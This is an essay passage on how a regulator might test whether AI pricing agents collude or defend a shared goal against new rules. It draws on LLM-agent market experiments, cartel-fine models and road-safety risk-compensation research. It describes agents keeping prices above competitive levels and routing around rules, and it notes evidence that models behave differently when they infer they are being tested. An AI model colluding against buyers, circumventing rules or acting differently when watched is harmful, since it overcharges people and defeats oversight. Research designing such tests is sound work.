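The outcome can also change when the market's rules stay the same. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets with identical products, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers and the competitive price is close to cost. They changed how a firm deploys its language model: what information the model receives, how often it decides and what form the decision takes.

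In one deployment, the model read the full history of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a price every period. Two such agents could keep prices well above the competitive level. In another, the model read a summary of its own past profits and, once every 25 periods, assigned a probability to each possible price. A program then drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. The prices set by two of these agents moved towards the competitive level.

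A change to the agents' interface caused this relocation. The kettle regulator's weekly limit on price changes would also alter the interface, not only the incentives. Agents would make fewer decisions, and their price histories would look different. If the price fell, the regulator might attribute the fall to the loss of fast retaliation when the real cause was that the agents had less information to coordinate on. The two deployments differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

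Bichler and colleagues also used a simple search rule to account for the second type of agent. Under this rule, an agent keeps most of its earlier probabilities, shifts some weight towards prices that have recently been profitable and tries only a few higher prices. The rule explains why these agents drive prices down when they compete with each other and how they profit from undercutting slower learners. It is a useful null model because anyone attributing a collective goal to such agents should first show behaviour that the rule doesn't produce.

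When agents in the same market are deployed in different ways, they can produce what looks like a division of labour. In one pairing, the first agent set a price every period using the full history, while the second couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent held a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less and take the sales. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then sometimes returned to the highest price allowed. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way.

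The first agent's restraint may be selfish, because constant undercutting could drive both prices down to cost, and the agent also profits from the occasional cuts. To an outside observer, though, it might seem to be sacrificing sales for the good of the pair.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments gave a settled group of agents advance notice of a rule while deliberately leaving them another way to reach the old outcome. They therefore can't show whether agents would act to counter a rule before it took effect. Garra tested a warning and a rule separately, but never together. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the agents about the fines and left a way around them, but the fines applied from the first round, so the agents had no earlier outcome to defend. Deshpande and Jacobson changed who ran the largest firms, which gave the remaining agents little chance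 to keep the price up profitably. These comparisons also don't show whose benefit any agent acted for.

A fuller version of the experiment could use the two-product market. The researchers would first let the agents divide the market with no rule in place, then announce in round 30 that fines for specialisation and concentration will begin in round 40. They would leave the firms free to restrict output in other ways and would judge the result by price.

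| What drives the firms | Before the fines begin | Once the fines apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own profit, without fear of retaliation | No need for a shared plan | Both firms sell both products, at about 63.3 |
| Own profit, with fear of retaliation | May agree tacitly on the new method early | Both firms sell both products but restrict output, at up to about 72.5 |
| Joint profit | May adopt the new method early | Both firms sell both products but restrict output, at about 72.5 |

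The last two rows have nearly the same predictions, so to tell them apart the researchers would then have to freeze one firm's output and tax away its profit, as in the duopoly. They would also need the usual control copies, some with the announcement withdrawn and some with no notice. Agents that start selling both products in round 35 while holding total output down would be preparing for the fines.

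This would take many more runs than the seven per prompt in Garra's study or the three per market in Deshpande and Jacobson's. Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle, at least with cheaper models, since Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100 in model fees.

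## What a verdict tells a regulator

A regulator would pay for such an experiment only if the result could change what it did next. Each explanation for a persistent price implies a different forecast of a new rule's effect, and the regulator can work out these forecasts before drafting it.

If the price is an ordinary equilibrium, a one-off intervention brings only a short improvement. In the duopoly with independent firms, the earlier shock lowered the price from 40 to 34, but its total effect over the whole recovery equals that of holding the price at 34 for two-thirds of a unit of time. A lasting subsidy of 9 per unit also lowers the price to 34 and keeps it there while the subsidy lasts. The regulator can calculate the subsidy's effect in advance from the pass-through of 2/3.

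Hysteresis is the exception because it can make the effect of a temporary measure permanent. A regulator that found two basins of attraction might therefore need to slow retaliation for only a year.

### Three routes to the same price

Suppose the five kettle shops have three ways to keep the price at €40 instead of €30. They can match one another's price cuts within minutes, stop advertising in one another's regions, or keep so little stock that a shop couldn't serve many extra customers if it cut its price. A shop needs only one of these at a time. Each shop that takes part adds €2 to the market price, and every €1 increase is worth €200 a week to each shop. Taking part is therefore worth €400 a week to the shop and €2,000 to all five together.

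Suppose fast matching costs a shop €50 a week, staying out of its rivals' regions costs €300 and keeping low stock costs €1,200. Suppose also that the shops can't tell which rivals have cut back on advertising or stock. The table shows the price as the regulator closes one route after another.

| Routes closed | Shops that know only fast matching | Self-interested shops that know all three | Group maximising joint profit |
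| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| Fast matching | €30 | €40 | €40 |
| Fast matching and advertising | €30 | €30 | €40 |
| All three | €30 | €30 | €30 |

Banning fast matching fails against self-interested shops because they have a cheap substitute. A shop will pay €300 for something worth €400 to it, but not €1,200. The group will pay €1,200 because low stock at one shop is worth €2,000 to the five together. After one ban, the self-interested shops and the group look the same, so a regulator that stopped there could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

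The group's price stays the same through two bans, but its profits fall. After costs, the high price is worth €1,950 a week to each shop with fast matching, €1,700 with advertising and €800 with low stock. A regulator that can see profits could therefore tell that the group is running out of cheap ways to keep the price high, even though the unchanged price makes the bans look ineffective.

If the shops could see who had restocked, each might hold off restocking for fear that the others would follow, and the price could again stay at €40 without any shared goal. With these figures, that could happen if each shop valued next week's profit at least half as much as this week's.

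The regulator could charge shops for the outcome instead of banning the means. Suppose each shop pays €200 a week for every €1 by which the average market price exceeds €30. A shop that adds €2 to that price pays €400 more and gains €400, so even fast matching isn't worth its €50 cost. The charge also works on the joint-profit group, because the five payments together cancel the group's €2,000 gain. The regulator doesn't need to know which routes exist, but it does need a good estimate of the competitive price. It must update that estimate when costs change, or it will penalise shops for passing on a rise in the price of steel.

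A group that pursued €40 for its own sake would keep paying the levy, €2,000 per shop per week, for as long as its members could afford it. That leaves the regulator three options. It can close the remaining routes, which is slow if it discovers each one only after banning the previous one. It can break the coordination, for example by delaying data on rivals' prices or bringing in a seller from outside the group. Or it can change the goal by having vendors retrain the agents or rewrite their prompts. Changing the goal deals with every route at once, but the regulator first has to find out where the goal comes from.

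### Fines that leave the price alone

Cartel law also penalizes the outcome, and the form of the penalty matters. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that sets a price each period and risks detection. If the authorities catch it, the cartel ends and each member pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages grow with every period of overcharging, though evidence of old overcharges gradually deteriorates.

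In this model, buyers become suspicious when prices change suddenly, so the cartel raises its price gradually. The price approaches a steady level $P^*$ at which

$$\pi'(P^*) = \frac{\delta\varphi}{1-\delta\beta(1-\varphi)}\;\gamma\,x'(P^*)$$

Here $\pi(P)$ is a member's profit per period, and $x(P)$ is the damage it does in one period, which is the overcharge per unit times the units it sells. A member that gets caught pays $\gamma$ times the damage. The discount factor is $\delta$, the share of past damages that remains provable from one period to the next is $\beta$, and the chance of detection while the price is steady is $\varphi$. The left side is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and the right side is the expected cost of the extra damages.

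The fixed fine doesn't appear in the equation. Once the price has settled, a small increase has almost no effect on the chance of detection and none on the size of the fine, so a cartel that faces only a fixed fine ends up charging the monopoly price. The fine can still slow the rise to that price, and a large enough fine can stop firms from forming a cartel at all.

The prices below are the model's results for the duopoly with a 5% chance of detection per period, a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\beta$ of 0.5. The baseline for damages is the independent firms' price of 40.

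| Penalty per firm if caught | Long-run price |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55 |
| Fixed fine of 2,000 | 55 |
| Fixed fine of 3,000 | 40, because the cartel isn't worth forming |
| Damages equal to the overcharge | 53.7 |
| Damages of three times the overcharge | 50.4 |

The fixed fine either stops the collusion or has no effect on the price. Colluding earns each firm an extra 112.5 per period, and the expected discounted fine is 0.045 times the full amount, so any fine below 2,500 leaves the price at 55. Damages instead lower the price gradually as the multiple rises.

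The cartel's price also depends on how the court calculates damages. Harrington finds that under the usual American formula, a tougher benchmark, meaning a lower estimate of what the price would have been without the cartel, raises the price because the cartel can reduce its damages by selling fewer units. If the court in this example measured single damages from the cost of 10 instead of from 40, the price would return to 55. Damages would then be a fixed share of profit, so they wouldn't change which price is most profitable. The kettle levy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many kettles a shop sells.

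The result about fines depends on what triggers detection. If a high price is suspicious in itself, a cartel that faces only fines has some reason to charge less. Harrington decided against making detection depend on the price level alone because the model then predicted a sudden jump in price followed by a decline, whereas real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised their prices over many periods. Harrington expects fines to have little effect on the long-run price if the price level plays only a small part in detection. The model also assumes that members are patient enough not to want to cheat.

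Experiments with AI agents haven't tested the result. Garra modelled the damages treatment on Harrington's paper but didn't try a fixed fine for comparison. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues imposed fines that were a share of profit. On Harrington's reasoning, such fines wouldn't change the most profitable price if the risk of a fine were constant. They could still reduce market division, because dividing the market triggered them.

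### Do drivers defend a level of risk?

Road safety researchers have long debated whether a population defends an outcome against new rules. In the early 1980s the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis theory, which holds that drivers have a target level of accident risk. Under this theory, drivers respond to safer cars or roads by going faster or paying less attention until the risk is back at the target. Lasting improvement then requires changing the target, for example by rewarding people for avoiding accidents.

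Wilde's theory closely resembles the collective-goal hypothesis, but each driver could be adjusting alone to a separate target. Even if Wilde was right, the population's accident rate would be a sum of individual adjustments, like the fees that independent firms add to get around a price cap. According to *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, full compensation would require people to have a simple sense of their accident risk, detect every change in it, and be able to cancel each change completely, without anyone being able to stop them. These requirements are demanding, and a regulator could look for a weak point in each.

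In the best-known experiment, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the experiment as a test of Wilde's theory, which predicted that the brakes would have no lasting effect on accidents. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers offset the added safety, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

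*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, compares the results with an engineering forecast. An analysis of past crashes had predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. In Munich, the taxis with these brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total number didn't change. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes probably did reduce harm, though by less than expected. Random assignment makes the Munich results better evidence than the German insurance figures, which showed higher crash rates for cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers were more likely to buy them.

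Wilde also relied on Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. People expected more accidents, but traffic deaths fell substantially, as they did when Iceland switched. The case for the theory in Wilde, Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, is that drivers overestimated the danger and took extra care. As they learned that the roads were safer than they had thought, they relaxed and the improvement disappeared.

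This is weak evidence for a target. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once people are used to it, so we should expect the old accident rate to return whether or not anyone is defending it. The switch worked like a state shock to drivers' caution, but testing the theory requires something that works like a rule change.

### Evans against Wilde

Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, compared the theory with a wide range of accident data and found that none of it fitted. He argued that even the one set of field data offered in support of the theory counted against it. He accepted that drivers can cancel out a safety measure completely, but found that this isn't particularly common, and concluded that the theory should be rejected. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, replied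 that Evans's seven cases didn't justify such a bold conclusion, and disputed them individually. For example, he called the first case consistent with the theory and the second mistaken.

In the 1991 chapter, Evans puts the question in a form that a market regulator could borrow:

$$\text{actual change} = (1+f) \times \text{change expected if nobody adapts}$$

If people don't adapt, $f$ is 0. If they cancel the change completely, as Wilde's theory predicts, $f$ is −1. The evidence covers the whole range:

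- Laws requiring seat belts reduced deaths by about as much as expected. Evans puts $f$ between −0.1 and 0.2.
- In one experiment, drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They therefore used up about three-quarters of the benefit, which makes $f$ about −0.74.
- In a study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings, cars hit 177 people at the marked ones and 31 at the unmarked ones. The marked crossings were busier, but each person using one was still about twice as likely to be hit. If the paint caused the difference, $f$ was below −1.

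These results rule out a universal $f$ of −1, and Evans's argument is much stronger on that point. They also suggest when adaptation is likely. Drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, but no safety change invisible to them has produced a measurable response. Similarly, pricing agents should adapt faster to a rule that affects every sale than to one that rarely matters.

An $f$ of −1 doesn't reveal a collective goal either, because the two selfish firms that used fees to cancel out the price cap would also score −1.

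Wilde's practical advice is better supported than his theory. In *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, Jackson tested 24 drivers and found that they had fewer accidents when the penalty for an accident was higher, but that changing the speed limit made no difference. Wilde cites a California programme that offered drivers a free one-year licence extension for each year without an accident, after which the accident rate fell by 22% in the first year. Both results favour rewarding or penalising people for the outcome over restricting one behaviour that affects it. Drivers with no target level of risk would respond in the same way if they weighed the benefits and drawbacks of taking risks.

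### What to measure, and for how long

Evans and Wilde disagreed partly because a safety measure can succeed on one metric and fail on another. Suppose a better road reduces accidents per kilometre by 20%, and drivers respond by going 75 km/h instead of 60. They now cover 25% more distance in an hour, so accidents per hour of driving stay the same. The total number of accidents falls by 20% if people drive the same distance as before, but doesn't change if they drive for the same number of hours.

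Wilde's theory concerns accidents per hour, but many of the figures used against it are per kilometre. Evans argues that the theory fails even so, because American deaths per distance travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and no plausible change in speed could offset a difference that large. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, objects that nobody can test the theory, because target risk can't be measured and no single index covers every kind of accident loss.

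Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggests that drivers may fail to compensate only where their surroundings give them no way to do so. When a simulated task did give them a way, they overcompensated on some behaviours. This is a reasonable point, so the rule-change protocol leaves a way to compensate. But researchers have to name the available means before they collect the data, because if they can decide afterwards that there were none, no result can count against the theory.

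The kettle regulator has to make the same choices. A rule might lower the listed price but not the total with delivery, or lower both while the shops sell a worse kettle. The Munich study shows that a count can hide a change in severity, so the regulator should record how much buyers overpay as well as how often prices are high.

The time window can matter just as much. Imagine a country with 1,000 road deaths a year that changes a rule and then has 800 deaths in the first year, 900 in the second and 1,000 in each year after that. A one-year study would report a 20% reduction and a five-year study 6%, but the lasting effect is zero. Over a longer window, changes in cars, roads and drinking habits also affect the number of deaths. The regulator needs comparison markets without the rule, observed for the same length of time, and should report the whole path of prices instead of a single average.

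### Does the regulator need to know about goals?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think a regulator doesn't need a verdict, since it can keep a rule that lowers the price and replace one that doesn't. Evans takes a similar view of traffic, where the only way to find $f$ is to introduce a measure and see what happens. He also warns against naming an observed response after an unproven explanation for it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make a related argument about AI: because a model's internal objectives are hard to verify, they would rather design institutions that make compliance advantageous whatever those objectives are.

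I find this persuasive for rules that are cheap, quick to assess and easy to reverse.

The weekly limit on price changes is probably one of them. The regulator can impose it for a few months, compare prices with those in similar markets, and repeal the limit if it fails.

Choosing a rule that nobody has tried is harder, because a response measured under one rule may not carry over to another (the Lucas critique). Suppose the regulator has measured the effect of a tax of 12 in a two-seller market and is now considering licensing a third seller with the same costs as the others.

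| Existing sellers | Price now | After a tax of 12 | After licensing a third seller instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, marginal cost of 10 plus own output | 55 | 61 | 46 |
| Maximising joint profit, constant cost of 10, newcomer stays independent | 55 | 61 | 40 |
| Maximising joint profit, constant cost of 10, newcomer joins them | 55 | 61 | 55 |

The measured response to the tax is the same in every case, but the forecast effect of the licence varies from a large price cut to none. Knowing whose profit the sellers are maximising narrows the range. To choose among the remaining forecasts, the regulator also has to know whether the newcomer would join the group.

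The regulator therefore needs a model that predicts how agents will respond to untried rules, and a verdict about goals is useful only as part of such a model. If a list of the agents' costs, information and available moves predicts those responses equally well, the regulator doesn't need the word "goal".

### The cost of being wrong

If the regulator mistakes an equilibrium for a collective goal, it may replace all five kettle agents for nothing or accuse firms of a conspiracy that doesn't exist. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may ban one route after another while buyers keep overpaying.

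To compare these errors using invented figures, suppose the high price costs buyers €10,000 a week, the weekly limit costs €20,000 to introduce and replacing the agents costs €150,000. The limit works only if the shops are independent, and replacement works only if the agents share a goal. If the regulator picks the wrong remedy, it notices after 26 weeks and then adds the other one. The last two columns use the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian example, 23% after the price returned and 78% after a costly sacrifice.

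| What the regulator does | Cost if the shops are independent | Cost if the agents share a goal | Expected cost at 23% | Expected cost at 78% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduces the limit first | €20,000 | €430,000 | €114,000 | €340,000 |
| Replaces the agents first | €430,000 | €150,000 | €366,000 | €212,000 |
| Does both at once | €170,000 | €170,000 | €170,000 | €170,000 |

If the probability of a collective goal is 23%, the regulator should start with the limit. At 78%, it should do both, even though a collective goal is the more likely explanation, because adding the limit has little downside and protects against a mistake. The recommendation changes at about 37%, so the regulator doesn't need to be close to certain before acting on a possible shared goal.

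Faster monitoring reduces the value of a verdict. If the regulator could spot a failed remedy in four weeks instead of 26, starting with the limit would cost about €168,000 on average even at 78%, slightly less than doing both. This supports the sceptic's argument in markets where prices are public and harm is easy to reverse. The argument is much weaker in a case like Critch's production web, where people might not discover that a remedy had failed until they depended on the firms they were trying to control.

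### Who could run the test

A vendor can run the whole test in simulation, and so can a regulator with the power to demand copies of the agents. Either can freeze one agent, tax another's profit or withdraw an announced rule without harming real buyers. The main weakness is that simulated buyers and rivals may not behave like real ones. A second is that language models can act differently when they infer that they are being tested, according to evidence cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

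An online marketplace can test real agents because it already has data on every price and sale, and it can randomly select products and delay their price changes or alter which sellers customers see. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales may profit from high prices, so the regulator should set the test design and outcome measure in advance and get the raw data.

A government can introduce a rule in stages, starting in some regions or product categories and choosing the order at random. This resembles the Munich study, which worked because the new brakes were assigned at random. The later groups serve as a comparison. Because they know the rule is coming, their early behaviour can reveal anticipation, but it doesn't reliably show how a market without the rule would behave.

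The rule can also affect places it doesn't yet cover. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports evidence that when the speed limit rose on some stretches of interstate highway in Alabama in 1987, crashes causing property damage increased on stretches where the limit stayed the same. Pricing software could spread an effect even further, because one agent may set a shop's prices nationwide. The regulator should therefore randomise between groups of shops that don't share agents, vendors or customers. If all five kettle shops use the same vendor, they count as one group, and the regulator will need other markets for comparison.
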